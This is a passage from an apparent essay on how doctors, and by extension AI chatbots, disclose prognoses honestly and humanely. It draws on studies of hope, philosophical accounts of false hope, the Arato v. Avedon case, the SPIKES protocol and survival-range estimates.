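What happens after the conversation also seems to matter. *What outcomes do studies use to measure the impact of prognostication* reports that some patients felt supported by doctors who told them their prognosis, while others felt abandoned and betrayed because the doctor never contacted them again. Patients in these studies learned their prognosis from doctors who could answer questions and see them again. A chatbot can give the same prognosis to someone who is alone at night, so we shouldn't assume that person would cope as well as the patients in these studies did.

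### Whether honesty takes away hope

*Hope and prognostic disclosure* (2007), by Mack, Wolfe and colleagues, is the best-known study of whether disclosure damages hope. It surveyed 194 parents of children in their first year of cancer treatment in Boston. The parents reported which elements of a prognosis they had received, such as the likelihood of a cure, numbers or written information. They also reported how often the oncologist's way of communicating made them feel hopeful.

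Parents who had received more elements were more likely to feel hopeful, with each extra element multiplying the odds by 1.77. Among parents whose child had less than a 25 per cent chance of a cure, each element multiplied the odds by 5.98.

Pallimed's *Prognostic disclosure & hope; ACP & death* (2007), a commentary on a palliative care blog, notes that only 11 per cent of the parents were in this group. That is about 21 people, so the figure of 5.98 could be far off. Parents who liked their oncologist may also have remembered the doctor as more thorough and more hopeful. That would fit the survey, in which parents who rated the communication highly had more than six times the odds of always feeling hopeful.

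The question also measured the hope that parents drew from the doctor's manner, which differs from how hopeful they were in general. A father could find his daughter's oncologist encouraging and still have lost hope of a cure. So the study suggests that doctors can be frank without being discouraging, but it doesn't show that a bad forecast leaves people's hope intact.

In an Australian study in the 2020 review, 126 people with incurable cancer rated whether various behaviours by a doctor would give them hope. Thirty per cent found survival statistics hopeful, 32 per cent found them unhopeful and the rest were neutral. But 82 per cent said euphemisms were not hopeful, and 75 per cent said the same of a doctor who avoided talking about the cancer and discussed only treatment. Doctors who discuss only treatment to protect a patient's hope may therefore be reducing it.

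### A trial of better conversations

An experiment might show what honest forecasts do if observational studies can't. Researchers can't easily tell some dying patients the truth and keep it from others, but they can train some doctors to talk about prognosis and compare their patients with those of other doctors. Epstein, Duberstein and colleagues did this in the VOICE trial, with 38 oncologists and 265 patients in New York and California (*Effect of a Patient-Centered Communication Intervention on Oncologist-Patient Communication, Quality of Life*, 2017).

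The oncologists in the training group had two sessions totalling less than two hours. They watched a short video and practised with actors who played patients with advanced cancer. The actors gave feedback on the practice and on up to two recordings of the doctors' real consultations. Their patients had an hour of coaching, usually with a family member or friend, and used a list of possible questions to choose what to ask at the next visit. Coaches followed up with up to three phone calls. The training for both doctors and patients covered taking an active part in the conversation, responding to emotions, discussing prognosis and treatment choices, and presenting information in a balanced way. Communication protocols for doctors teach many of the same skills.

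Recordings showed that the conversations improved on the trial's combined score. An average visit had 5.7 more statements in which patients took an active part, an increase of 44 per cent. It also had 0.6 more responses to emotion and 1.4 more statements about prognosis and treatment choices. Active participation was the only separate measure with a statistically significant improvement.

The training did not clearly change patients' understanding of their prognosis. Epstein and colleagues asked doctors and patients to estimate the chance of surviving two years on a scale with steps such as 90, 75 and 50 per cent. The two answers were at least two steps apart for 59 per cent of patients in the training group and 62 per cent in the other group. For the chance of a cure, the figures were 39 and 44 per cent. The trial also found no significant differences in quality of life, aggressive treatment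 in the last month of life or use of hospice care. It did not find that the training harmed patients' relationships with their doctors.

The trial is a weak test of honest forecasts because the training changed the forecasts so little, though the results could also mean that beliefs are hard to change. The extra 1.4 statements about prognosis and treatment choices may not have included a survival estimate. Half of the patients lived longer than 16 months, so any effect of one coached visit could have faded long before they made decisions about dying. The clinics were also in areas that already used relatively little aggressive treatment, which left less room to reduce it.

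*Communication interventions in adult and pediatric oncology*, a review of attempts to improve such conversations, describes a second randomised trial, by Paladino and colleagues, which also combined training for clinicians with lists of questions for patients but had a different mix of results. The trial did not achieve its main aims of matching care to patients' goals and helping them feel more at peace at the end of life. But patients reported less anxiety, which is some evidence against the fear that talking more about serious illness must make people more distressed.

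Many patients remain unaware of their prognosis until close to death. For *Prognostic awareness and its association with health outcomes* (2022), Ozdemir, Chaudhry and colleagues surveyed 176 people in Singapore twice in the last year of their lives. The share who knew that treatment was unlikely to cure them rose only from 39 to 46 per cent.

### Families who felt misled

Over-hopeful forecasts also affect caregivers who outlive the patient. For *Communicatively Constructing the Bright and Dark Sides of Hope* (2017), Koenig Kellas, Castle and colleagues interviewed ten bereaved caregivers in the United States. One, whom the paper calls Karen, said the hope that practitioners had given her and her husband was "misleading, very misleading". She wished the practitioners had been more open about how the disease would progress.

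Karen wanted to talk to her husband about dying, but he would not give up hope of beating the cancer. Her parents didn't talk about dying either, perhaps because they feared upsetting her. Another woman, Sylvia, often wanted to ask her husband how he felt about his approaching death, but held back because she didn't want to discourage him and thought he might just recover.

Family members also pretend to be hopeful for one another's sake. Michelle urged her mother to stay positive and continue chemotherapy that was making her miserable. Her mother told Michelle's husband that she was tired and was continuing for Michelle's sake. She apparently had no false hope, but she still went through treatment she might otherwise have refused. An honest forecast given only to the patient would not have prevented this.

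Reassurance can also lose its effect. Brian's mother kept telling him the next treatment would work, but after the fifth or sixth treatment he had almost no hope left. Jackson said people's assurances helped at first but later became white noise.

These accounts show what the caregivers felt they had lost, but we can't tell from them what the doctors said. Karen's husband may have heard a clear warning and passed on something softer, or she may have remembered the hopeful parts. All ten caregivers were white and most were middle class, so other families' experiences may differ. Still, their regrets resemble those of the Dutch patients and relatives who wished they had spent the months of treatment differently. Half of the ten instead described how the family came to accept that a cure was impossible and began to hope for a comfortable death.

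### False despair

A forecast can also be too gloomy. In July 2020 Kiley Daniels, an 18-year-old from Missouri, had a seizure and learned that she had glioblastoma, the aggressive brain cancer her father was dying of. Christianity Today's *How ChatGPT Revealed a False Diagnosis* (2026) reports that doctors predicted she would live three more months. She wrote a will, chose a casket and married her boyfriend, Cole Lemasters, that December.

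Lemasters was still alive five years later, with no sign that the tumour had returned. She pasted her latest scan report into ChatGPT, which suggested she might not have glioblastoma. In 2021 the World Health Organization had reclassified tumours with a particular mutation in the IDH1 gene as astrocytoma, a less aggressive cancer. Lemasters uploaded about 60 pages of her old records, and the chatbot found the mutation in a report on her original biopsy. Her neuro-oncologist confirmed the new diagnosis.

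Daniels did have a serious brain cancer and was treated for it, but the false forecast affected how she spent five years. She put off college because it seemed pointless, and the couple avoided talking about children or careers and planned only as far as the next scan. After the correction, she felt guilty for surviving when others had not.

The forecast may have been too gloomy even for the original diagnosis. Christianity Today gives a median survival of 14 to 18 months for glioblastoma, several times the three months she was told to expect. Her doctors may have had reasons for a shorter estimate, but the article doesn't mention any.

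The correction could also lead to too much hope. Lemasters now says his wife's life expectancy is "in decades", but the article gives a median survival of 7 to 15 years for her type of tumour. Five stable years improve her outlook, though not necessarily by that much. The article also puts five-year survival near 50 per cent, which can't be right if at least half of patients live seven years. ChatGPT described a tiny new spot on her latest scan as a common side effect of earlier treatment, but the article doesn't report what her doctors thought of it.

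A forecast that is accurate for a group can still cause false despair if a patient takes it as a deadline. In the earlier example of 100 people with a median survival of eight months, 10 were still alive after five years. One of those ten could have given up her job and spent her savings because she expected to die within eight months.

### How a gloomy forecast can fulfil itself

A gloomy forecast becomes more dangerous when doctors or patients use it to decide about treatment. Suppose 100 people are on life support after severe brain injuries, and 30 of them would survive with full treatment. Their doctor believes only 5 would, so she recommends withdrawing life support from all of them. Their families agree, and all 100 die.

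The hospital's records would then show a forecast of 5 per cent survival and an actual survival of zero. The signed error is plus 5 percentage points, so the doctor looks slightly too hopeful. Compared with what full treatment could have achieved, her forecast was 25 points too pessimistic, and 30 people died because of it. Another doctor who learned from these records would expect nobody with such injuries to survive, and an AI model trained on them would predict the same.

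Most of the hospital deaths in the San Francisco intensive care study followed the withdrawal of life support, but many of those patients would probably have died anyway, so nobody can tell from the deaths alone how many forecasts were wrong.

A patient can also make a gloomy forecast come true by acting on it. Joe Riley refused leukaemia treatment because of a pessimistic belief, and he died. Earlier treatment might have prevented or delayed his death, so his death doesn't necessarily show that the belief was right.

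This makes overly hopeful forecasts easier to detect than overly gloomy ones. If a patient dies sooner than forecast, the family knows the forecast was too hopeful. But when treatment stops because of a forecast that was too gloomy, the patient dies as predicted. Doctors can discover that mistake only in patients like Daniels, who are treated despite the forecast and live.

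## What hope is, and when giving it is wrong

Doctors who soften a forecast often say they are protecting the patient's hope, and their critics reply that the hope is false. These claims depend on what hope is and what can make it false, and philosophers disagree about both questions.

### Beyond wanting and believing

Most recent philosophical work starts from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) calls the standard account. On this account, a person hopes for something if she wants it and believes that it is possible but not certain. If she believes it is impossible, she can only wish for it. The account sets no minimum probability, so she can hope for a cure that she considers very unlikely. An optimist, by contrast, gives the good outcome a better than even chance, or rates its chance higher than other people do on the same evidence.

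The standard account can't explain why two people with the same desire and belief may differ in how strongly they hope. The philosopher Adrienne Martin gives the example of Alan and Bess, who both have terminal cancer and have joined an early trial of a new drug. They want a cure equally badly, and both know that the drug has less than a 1 per cent chance of working. Bess's hope of being in that 1 per cent keeps her going. Alan mostly thinks about how slim his chances are, and his hope is much weaker.

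Luc Bovens adds mental imaging to the definition of hope. On his view, Bess hopes more because she spends time picturing being well. Critics object that a despairing person may also picture the recovery he doesn't expect, perhaps in painful detail.

In *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, Philip Pettit (2004) accepts that desire and belief may be enough for hope in a loose sense, but argues that more substantial hope also means acting as if the outcome will happen or has a good chance of happening, much as cautious people act as if something they fear may well happen. Bess, for example, knows the figure but sets it aside when she plans her week. Martin objects that hopeful people usually think the actual odds are good enough to try, rather than acting as if the odds were better than they are.

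Victoria McGeer, in *The Art of Good Hope* (2004), connects hope with a person's power to act. Bess can't make the drug work, but she stays ready to act whenever it might do some good, and the people around her can strengthen or weaken that readiness. This account explains less about hopes that give a person nothing to do, such as the hope that a relative did not suffer before he died. McGeer treats these as an extended use of the word "hope".

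Martin's own account explains hope by how people treat their odds of an outcome and their desire for it. Bess considers a 1 per cent chance of a cure good enough to permit hopeful activities, such as making plans or daydreaming about recovery, and treats her desire for a cure as a reason for them. Alan has the same belief and desire but doesn't treat them this way. Critics reply that this account makes hope too deliberate, since people sometimes keep hoping when they think they shouldn't.

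None of these accounts requires Bess to be wrong about her chances, so a doctor can't conclude that a patient has misunderstood her forecast just because she has strong hope. In *Hope and Deception*, Ruddick (1999) describes a related conflict between patients, who often have "possibility-hopes" that need only the belief that something could happen, and doctors, who more often have "probability-hopes" that follow the likely outcome. If a doctor says there is no hope because a cure is very unlikely, and a patient insists there is hope because a cure is possible, they may think they disagree even though they agree about the odds.

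### Three definitions of false hope

Suppose the woman whose cancer has a median survival of eight months asks about an experimental treatment. Her doctor says it has given lasting remission to 2 in 100 people like her. She understands the figure, accepts that it applies to her and hopes to be one of the two.

In *'False hope' in assisted reproduction*, Accoe and Segers argue that it makes sense to call a hope false only if the outcome is impossible, and only from an outside perspective. The outside perspective is needed because, on the standard account, someone who learned that her recovery was impossible would stop hoping for it. If 2 in 100 patients recover, a patient's hope of recovery is not false by this definition, even if she believes that the treatment works 80 per cent of the time. Doctors can rarely rule out recovery completely, so the definition would count very few over-hopeful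 patients as having false hope.

*Misaligned hope and conviction in health care* defines false hope more broadly, as hope without a realistic understanding of the chances of success and failure, which includes hope based on inflated probabilities. Bert Musschenga, in *Is There a Problem With False Hope?* (2019), examines whether the beliefs behind a hope are true and well supported. The woman passes this test too, because she believes the correct figure and got it from a reliable source.

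Whether a belief is true and whether it is well supported are separate questions. If a laboratory mixed up two samples and the doctor told the woman in good faith that her chance was 40 per cent, she would have good reason to believe it, even though it was false. If she had guessed the correct figure of 2 per cent from a dream, her belief would be true but unsupported. A doctor deciding whether to correct a patient mainly needs to know whether the belief is true. Its support matters more for judging the patient's reasoning.

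Correcting an inflated probability need not end a patient's hope. If she thought her chance of recovery was 80 per cent and learns that it is 2 per cent, she can still want to recover and believe it possible. *Development and Psychometric Evaluation of the Hope in Medicine Scale* separates realistic hopes, such as needing less medication, from wishful ones, such as a cure, and reports that patients often considered their own wishful hopes unrealistic. It also describes "utopian" hopes, such as the hope that taking part in a study will help other people, which a patient could keep even if the treatment failed her.

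Some philosophers think that hope is rational only above a minimum probability. If the minimum were 5 per cent, the woman's hope would be irrational, although none of her beliefs would be false. A single minimum for every case seems hard to set, since a 2 per cent chance of surviving may deserve far more attention than a 2 per cent chance of winning a small prize.

Under a third definition, hope is false when it crowds out a person's other goals. In *Hope is hazardous* (2021), Richard Smith warns that hope can delay palliative care and make people more vulnerable to quacks. Marleen Eijkholt does not define false hope in her paper on "false hope harms" (2020), but she describes harms of this kind to patients and the wider community, and argues that clinicians have a duty not to encourage false hope. By this third definition, whether the woman's hope is false depends on what she does. The table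 compares her with three other patients.

| Patient | False if the outcome is impossible | False if the chance is inflated | False if other goals are crowded out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the chance is 2%, joins the trial and writes a will | No | No | No |
| Knows the chance is 2% and puts off everything else until she recovers | No | No | Yes |
| Thinks the chance is 80%, but writes a will anyway | No | Yes | No |
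| Thinks the chance is 2% when the drug cannot work, and writes a will | Yes | Yes | No |

The second patient may be making a serious mistake, but "false" is an odd word for it because she believes nothing false. Martin's account describes the problem better. The patient may be wrong about what a 2 per cent chance justifies. It could justify joining a trial, but not leaving young children without a guardian.

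She may also be making no mistake. A similar dispute concerns patients who do misjudge their chances. *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* reports that some scholars think unrealistic optimism threatens autonomy because it leads people to choices they would not otherwise make. Others reply that it does so only if the choices clearly conflict with the patient's values and goals. A woman who cares more about a small chance of recovery than about quiet months at home isn't neglecting her goals when she pursues that chance.

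Bobier, in *A critical examination of the false hope harms argument*, replies that Eijkholt's argument fails, partly because a patient who knows her odds can also delay palliative care or demand a useless treatment, so these harms don't show that her hope is false. Doctors may still refuse to provide a treatment that is useless or too dangerous, but they should give that as the reason. *The ‘false hope’ argument in discussions on expanded access to investigational drugs* similarly rejects false hope as a reason to deny experimental drugs to patients who understand the odds and risks. It counts hope as false only if the outcome is impossible or the hope rests on mistaken beliefs.

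Giving someone hope can be wrong even if the hope isn't false. *Where There's Hope, There's Life* argues that a patient who takes up a new hope gains a new goal, often judges her options against it, and accepts greater risks to reach it. Suppose a woman who expects to live eight months is offered a trial with a 2 per cent chance of recovery. She compares the trial with those eight months and decides that its side effects are too dangerous. Her doctor then describes the two people who recovered and what they are doing now. She starts to compare everything with a full recovery, so eight months at home looks like a loss and the trial looks worth the danger. She still knows that her chance is 2 per cent. If the doctor told her those stories to recruit her, he manipulated her without giving her any false beliefs.

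### Protecting hope

Colgrove (2022) observes in *Deception, intention and clinical practice* that people often make two claims that seem to conflict: clinicians should not deceive their patients, and deception is sometimes in a patient's best interest. People who want to protect patients' hope give more weight to the second claim.

Their case begins with a doctor's duty to help. A hopeful patient has a reason to take her medicine, do her exercises and keep to a difficult diet. Swiss doctors and nurses interviewed for *The role of hope for health professionals in rehabilitation* (Amati, Grignoli and colleagues, 2019) said that even the best therapists fail if a patient doesn't believe improvement is possible. Losing hope might also do direct harm. Tufts Now's *Hope and Hype* (2014) quotes Fred Rosner, a writer on Jewish medical ethics, who warned that a patient who gives up hope may suffer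 severe anguish and die sooner.

Not all defenders of this position accept that it violates autonomy. *Instilling Hope and Respecting Patient Autonomy* (2005) discusses a claim by the physicians Eric Cassell and Thomas Duffy that severe illness takes away a patient's autonomy, so the duty to help should come first. Ruddick argues instead that if autonomy means the capacity to lead a life one has chosen, hope can protect it even when the hope depends on deception. A pianist with two months to live might spend them playing if she thinks she has years, but in bed if she knows the truth.

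Critics can answer that Rosner's fear lacks support, since studies of honest forecasts have found little evidence of lasting distress on average. Defenders can reply that a few patients may still suffer badly despite that average. Critics can also object that effort can't cure an incurable cancer the way it can rebuild a weak leg. Defenders can reply that hope may still get a dying patient out of bed to see her friends. That is true, but she only needs to hope for a good afternoon, which doesn't require a false belief about her survival.

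The objection about discovery is harder to answer. A patient who finds out that her doctor deceived her loses both her hope and her trust in the doctor, perhaps in the last weeks of her life. A defender might reply that many patients will die without finding out, but Ruddick reminds doctors to count the harms of successful deceptions too. The pianist, for example, may play happily for two months and never say goodbye to her son.

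Cassell and Duffy's argument also proves less than it seems to. A patient in severe pain may be unable to think about her future today but able to next week. Her condition would then justify waiting to tell her, but not permanently deciding for her what she should know.

Therapeutic privilege, a narrower way to protect a patient, allows a doctor to withhold relevant information to prevent serious physical or psychological harm. The standard California jury instruction, quoted in the state Supreme Court's *Arato v. Avedon* (1993), excuses a doctor who had good grounds to think that the news would upset the patient too much to rationally weigh the risks of refusing treatment, a test that ordinary sadness would not meet.

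The usual objection is that doctors can't reliably predict how a particular person will react. Kropf (2026), in *Unjust silence*, imagines three people who learn they have only a few months to live. The news overwhelms one, relieves another, and gives the third a basis for planning. Kropf adds that a doctor who barely knows a patient may rely on prejudice, for example about her age. One reply is that a doctor has to make some prediction whenever she gives bad news, and that the privilege can be brief. A doctor who fears that a patient will kill himself tonight may be right to wait until he has company, but that fear gives her no reason to keep the truth from him for months.

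### Full disclosure

On the opposing view, the patient needs the forecast to decide how to spend the rest of her life. She can't sensibly choose between chemotherapy and a month by the sea if only her doctor knows roughly how long she has. If the doctor hides the forecast because it might change her choice, the doctor has in effect chosen for her.

Supporters also deny that the truth destroys hope. Tufts Now reports that Rabbi Elliot Dorff, who has worked in hospice care, concluded that most terminally ill people do much better if they know the truth, even when it takes away a false hope. According to BMJ's *The dual nature of hope at the end of life* (2017), clinicians who tell the truth in good time and with compassion may help patients grieve and replace an unrealistic hope of recovery with a more resilient one. These are clinicians' and counsellors' impressions rather than measurements,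 but they match the accounts of bereaved families who described moving from hope for a cure to hope for a comfortable death.

One objection to full disclosure is that nobody could absorb every study and every risk. A supporter can answer that full disclosure covers only what matters to the patient's decisions. Another objection is that forecasts are unreliable, which Tufts Now gives as a reason not to destroy all hope. But the doctor can disclose the uncertainty too, by telling the woman that half of patients like her die within eight months and that one in ten is alive after five years.

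*Hope pluralism in antenatal palliative care*, which concerns parents who may lose a baby, argues that a doctor who has given accurate figures should also be concerned with what the patient makes of them, because caring for people means responding to what they need. It asks professionals to listen to and explore hopes they don't share, but not to endorse a hope that has no prospect of coming true. Similarly, Ruddick suggests that doctors can sometimes widen their own hopes to include what gives a patient's life its meaning, instead of only trying to lower the patient's hopes.

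The most serious objection to disclosure concerns people who don't want to know. If a man asks his doctor not to tell him how long he has to live and she tells him anyway, she overrides the autonomy that was supposed to justify disclosure. A supporter of disclosure can reply that the man can't make an autonomous choice about treatment in ignorance. But he may need only part of the forecast to choose. He could learn that chemotherapy will not cure him, and what it is likely to do to him, without hearing a number of months.

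### Letting the patient decide

The third position gives patients control over information as well as treatment, because patients differ in what they want to know. *Head and neck cancer patients' preferences for individualized prognostic information* (Hoesseini, Dronkers and colleagues, 2020) reports that all 21 Dutch patients considered it important to hear something about their life expectancy, and 13 considered it very important. Only some wanted numbers, while others were content with words such as "curable". The preference for numbers was stronger if the prognosis was poor, and most patients did not want to discuss survival soon after the diagnosis.

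These patients had finished treatment 6 to 18 months earlier, and the researchers excluded anyone whose cancer might have returned. Most were therefore imagining a poor prognosis, and might have wanted something different if they had faced one. In the first group, some people thought "five-year survival" meant they had only five years to live, so a patient who declines such a number may have misunderstood what the doctor is offering.

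Critics object that patients can't decide whether they want information without knowing what it is. They also object that asking can itself reveal bad news, because if a doctor asks "How much do you want to know?" only when the news is bad, the patient will guess. The doctor can avoid this second problem by asking every patient before the results arrive. She should also ask again later, because a patient who didn't want numbers at first may change their mind.

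Another worry is that doctors will treat a patient's silence as a refusal to hear the prognosis, as they did on the Dutch lung cancer ward. But the right not to know applies only when a patient has chosen not to know, and a patient who has never faced the question hasn't made that choice. Doctors therefore have a reason to ask patients whether they want to know, and can't cite the right to justify avoiding the subject.

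A patient's refusal to hear a prognosis can also affect other people. A mother who won't hear hers may not arrange care for her children. The doctor can respect her wish and still tell her that some decisions should not wait, or ask whether she would like someone else to hear the prognosis.

In some cultures, the family hears the prognosis first and decides what to tell the patient. Defenders argue that a sick woman may see herself as part of a family before she sees herself as an individual, and may want her children to carry the burden. They say that insisting she hear the news alone imposes someone else's idea of independence on her. Opponents reply that a custom doesn't show what this woman wants, and that relatives may be protecting themselves. Both sides can accept the doctor asking her early on who should hear the news and who should make decisions. If she answers "Talk to my son",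 the doctor respects her choice by telling him first. But if she later asks the doctor directly whether she is dying, her earlier answer no longer justifies keeping the news from her, even if her son has begged the doctor to say nothing.

### What honesty rules out

A doctor can give the woman too much hope in several ways, and they are not equally dishonest. The doctor lies if she says, "You probably have four years", knowing this is false and wanting the woman to believe it. She misleads the woman with true statements if she mentions only patients who outlive the median, hoping the woman will conclude she has years. She withholds information if she gives no estimate. She chooses an emphasis if she gives all the figures but begins with the long-term survivors rather than the median.

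Kropf draws on the ethicist Daniel Sokol, who argues that deliberate deception depends on the speaker's intention, what the listener can reasonably expect, and whether the listener ends up deceived. A doctor who passes on the wrong laboratory result in good faith has not deceived the patient in this sense, even though she now has a false belief.

Withholding a fact can be deceptive when the listener can reasonably expect to be told it. If a patient asks whether her scan showed anything serious, she can reasonably expect to hear about a new tumour. A doctor who answers by describing the next drug lets her think there is none. The doctor could instead say, "There is something we need to discuss, and I'd like your husband to be here." That would withhold the same fact for a day without deceiving anyone.

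One of the Swiss rehabilitation doctors described another honest way to withhold a verdict. When a patient is sure he will soon cook for his family, staff let him try in the clinic's kitchen. He may find that making coffee takes him 20 minutes, and so learn his limits without a doctor telling him. This works in rehabilitation because a failed attempt does little harm and leaves time to adjust. A dying patient who learns her prognosis only from her own decline may have no time left to act on it.

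People sometimes excuse misleading statements by saying that the listener drew the false conclusion herself and could have asked another question. That excuse may be fair between two people haggling over a car, but it is much weaker in medicine, where a frightened patient depends on her doctor's knowledge and may not know what to ask. If the doctor chose words to produce the false belief, the patient is as badly informed as she would have been after a lie.

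A demand for honesty should therefore rule out lies, true statements chosen to mislead, and silence that the patient will take for good news. Openly withholding information is not dishonest, although it may still be wrong if the patient needs it. Emphasis is unavoidable, because one fact has to come first, but it becomes dishonest if the doctor uses it to leave the patient with a belief that the figures don't support. One test is whether the doctor could explain her choice to the patient. She would pass if she began with the people who live longest because the patient had asked about them, but not if she did so to keep the patient from noticing the median.

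### Arato v. Avedon

American law treats some of these acts differently from others, as a Californian case shows. In July 1980 Miklos Arato, a 42-year-old electrical contractor, was having a kidney removed when the surgeon found a tumour on his pancreas. The surgeon cut out the tumour and referred him to a group of oncologists. On their questionnaire for new patients, Arato answered that he wanted to know the truth about his condition rather than have the doctor "bear the burden" for him.

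The oncologists recommended chemotherapy and radiation. They later testified that they had told Arato and his wife that most people with pancreatic cancer die of it, that his was at serious risk of returning, and that it would be incurable if it did. They also said they had told him that the treatment was unproven in cases like his and that he could refuse it. But neither they nor the surgeon gave him survival statistics, which the surgeon thought he was too anxious to be given. Melvin Avedon, his chief oncologist, testified that such patients "wanted to be told the truth, but did not want a cold shower". The doctors said that in more than 70 visits, neither Arato nor his wife had asked about his life expectancy.

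Arato's wife testified that the doctors had told him he was "clear" of cancer, and the couple thought he was cured. The cancer returned in the spring of 1981, and he died that July. His wife and children sued, arguing that only 5 to 10 per cent of people with pancreatic cancer live five years. They said that if he had known this, he would have refused the treatment, spent his last months at peace with his family and put his business in order. The business failed after his death.

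The jury found that the doctors had disclosed everything relevant to his treatment decision. An appeals court ordered a new trial, reasoning that a warning about recurrence was "meaningless" without some idea of how deadly this cancer was. In 1993 the California Supreme Court unanimously restored the jury's verdict.

The court refused to require doctors to disclose survival statistics. Doctors had to disclose all material information, meaning what a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant when deciding whether to accept the treatment. Juries would decide case by case whether they had done so. Arato had ticked a box saying he wanted to be told the truth, but this did not add to the doctors' duty. The doctors also did not have to tell him things that mattered only to his business, because a physician "is not the patient's financial adviser".

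Under the ruling, doctors still had to explain any known risk of death or serious harm from a treatment, and could not misrepresent the patient's condition. The court also rejected a jury instruction that a doctor's primary duty is to do what is best for the patient. It called this a clear misstatement of the law, but one unlikely to have changed the verdict.

The court's reasoning about statistics is only partly convincing. It called figures for whole populations inherently unreliable as a guide to one patient's fate. Arato's tumour was unusually small in extent and the surgeon seemed to have removed it completely, so the general figure may well have been too pessimistic for him. But his doctors could have given him the figure and explained why his chances might be better. He would then have known whether long survival was common or rare, even though the figure couldn't predict how long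 he would live.

The jury also did not decide whether anyone had misled him, because the trial judge had dismissed a claim of fraud and deceit and left only negligence to consider. If a doctor did call him "clear", the word may have fairly described his latest tests, and he may still have taken it to mean he was cured.

Knowing the survival rate might not have changed what Arato did. In March 1981 he read in the *Los Angeles Times* that only 1 per cent of men with pancreatic cancer live five years, and he took the article to his oncologists. His wife testified that one of them told him the statistics did not apply to his case, but the oncologist denied saying so. Arato continued the chemotherapy and apparently made no changes to his business or his estate.

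## Norms for honest and humane disclosure by AI

Doctors have worked out protocols for telling patients bad news, and many of the steps could also guide an AI model's answers. Other steps depend on a doctor who knows the patient and will see her again, so a chatbot needs substitutes for those steps.

### How clinicians give a forecast

The best-known protocol is SPIKES, an acronym for its six steps, which Walter Baile, Robert Buckman and colleagues published in 2000 for doctors who treat cancer. The doctor starts with the setting, arranging a private room, enough time and a relative if the patient wants one there. She then checks the patient's perception by asking what he already understands, because a man who thinks his surgeon removed the whole tumour needs a different conversation from one who knows it has spread. The third step is the invitation, in which she finds out how much he wants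 to hear. Only after that, she shares her knowledge, first warning him that the news is bad and then explaining it in small pieces and plain words. She responds to his emotions before adding anything, since a shocked person takes in little. Finally, they agree on a strategy, and she uses a summary to check whether he has understood.

Another approach is one doctors often describe as "Hope for the best, and prepare for the worst." Anthony Back, Robert Arnold and Timothy Quill made this the title of a 2003 article on how to talk about dying with patients who still want treatment. A doctor might say that she hopes the chemotherapy works, and then ask who should make decisions if the patient becomes too ill to make them. The patient can then plan for death without feeling that he has given up. But he can't prepare much if the doctor mentions the worst case and moves straight on to the next drug,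 as some of the Detroit oncologists did.

In *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma*, Fortunato, Scharf and colleagues (2026) recommend spreading the prognosis over several visits. At the first visit, the oncologist would tell the patient that this brain cancer is incurable and that his thinking will probably decline. The oncologist would normally wait until two or three months after the diagnosis to estimate how long the patient may live.

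The first two facts come early because the patient needs them to make decisions. He can't give informed consent to treatment if he thinks it might cure him. He should also soon choose someone to decide for him and tell that person what he wants, because about half of patients with fast-growing gliomas, the group of tumours that includes glioblastoma, already have a reduced ability to make medical decisions at diagnosis.

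Fortunato and colleagues give three reasons for delaying the survival estimate. Patients forget 40 to 80 per cent of what clinicians tell them, and the first visit already covers the disease, the drugs and the treatment schedule. Patients may also accept the news more readily from a doctor they have come to trust. Finally, some tumour tests that affect the forecast take four to six weeks. Their results can even change the diagnosis, as a mutation in Kiley Daniels's tumour eventually did.

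Fortunato and colleagues argue that a patient who knows his disease is incurable can plan and make the first treatment decisions before the doctor estimates how long he has. This is their reply to the objection that the doctor is withholding something he has a right to know. But if he asks at the first visit how long he has, they say the doctor must answer as fully and accurately as she can. She should also give the estimate sooner to very frail patients who may want no treatment, and to anyone about to join a trial.

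The exception for patients who ask is essential because the schedule would otherwise let doctors put off the conversation they most want to avoid. But a patient who doesn't know an estimate is available may not think to ask for one. The doctor could solve this by telling him at the first visit that they can discuss survival whenever he wants. The proposal rests on earlier research and its authors' clinical experience, and they call for studies to test it.

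### How to give a range

Median survival alone doesn't show how widely patients differ, and many people don't know what the term means. Fortunato and colleagues, who often explain it to their own patients in plain words, cite a study in which 73 per cent of women with breast cancer did not understand it.

If we know only the median, we can estimate a range by assuming that the risk of death stays constant. The share of patients still alive after a given time is then:

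share alive = 0.5^(time / median)

Suppose median survival is 12 months and the risk of death stays constant. Half of the patients die in the first year, and half of those remaining die in the second, so a quarter live past 24 months. A tenth die within about 2 months and a quarter within about 5, while a tenth live past about 40.

Belinda Kiely, Martin Stockler and colleagues in Australia arrived at similar figures from real data. In survival curves from trials of chemotherapy for advanced breast cancer, they found that simple multiples of the median described the spread well. They suggest presenting three scenarios: a worst case for the tenth or so of patients who die within a quarter of the median survival time, a typical case for the half who live between half and double the median, and a best case for the tenth or so who live at least three times the median.

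| Share of patients who have died | Constant risk, median 12 months | Kiely and colleagues' multiples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 months | 3 months |
| 25% | 5 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 12 months |
| 75% | 24 months | 24 months |
| 90% | 40 months | 36 months |

The trial patients' survival times were slightly less spread out than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that people have to be fairly well to join a trial, so fewer die in the first months.

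Under the constant-risk assumption, someone who has already lived a year with a median survival of 12 months would also still have a median of 12 months ahead of her. Many patients would find this surprising.

Real risks often change. After major surgery, many of the deaths may come in the first few weeks, and people who survive those weeks have much better prospects. In other illnesses the risk climbs as the body weakens, so survival times cluster more closely around the median. The assumption of constant risk fails most seriously when treatment works very well for a few patients. Of the 100 people with a median of eight months in the earlier example, 10 were alive after five years. The formula would predict fewer than one. A model that used the formula for this group would leave out the long-term survivors and give patients too little hope.

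A model should therefore use the recorded survival of similar patients when it can find it, and multiples of the median only when it can't. The range also describes how much patients differ and doesn't account for error in the median. If the median is out of date, every figure in the range will be off too.

### What differs for a chatbot

Even a chatbot that knew every step of SPIKES would be in a very different position from a doctor. The table lists six differences and a possible response to each.

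| Difference | Why it matters | What a chatbot can do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing records | One scan report may omit the tumour's mutations or an earlier treatment | Name the missing facts that would change the forecast most |
| No examination | It can't see that someone is thin, breathless or confused | Ask what the person can still do in a day |
| No follow-up | Nobody may notice if the person despairs or misunderstands | Check understanding now and help arrange support |
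| Uncertain identity | The user could be the patient, her son or a student | Ask whose illness it is before giving a personal forecast |
| Long private conversations | Repeated pleas can wear down a forecast with no witness | Compare each new estimate with the first one |
| Great scale | The same error can reach everyone who asks | Leave correction to the developer, who can fix it for everyone |

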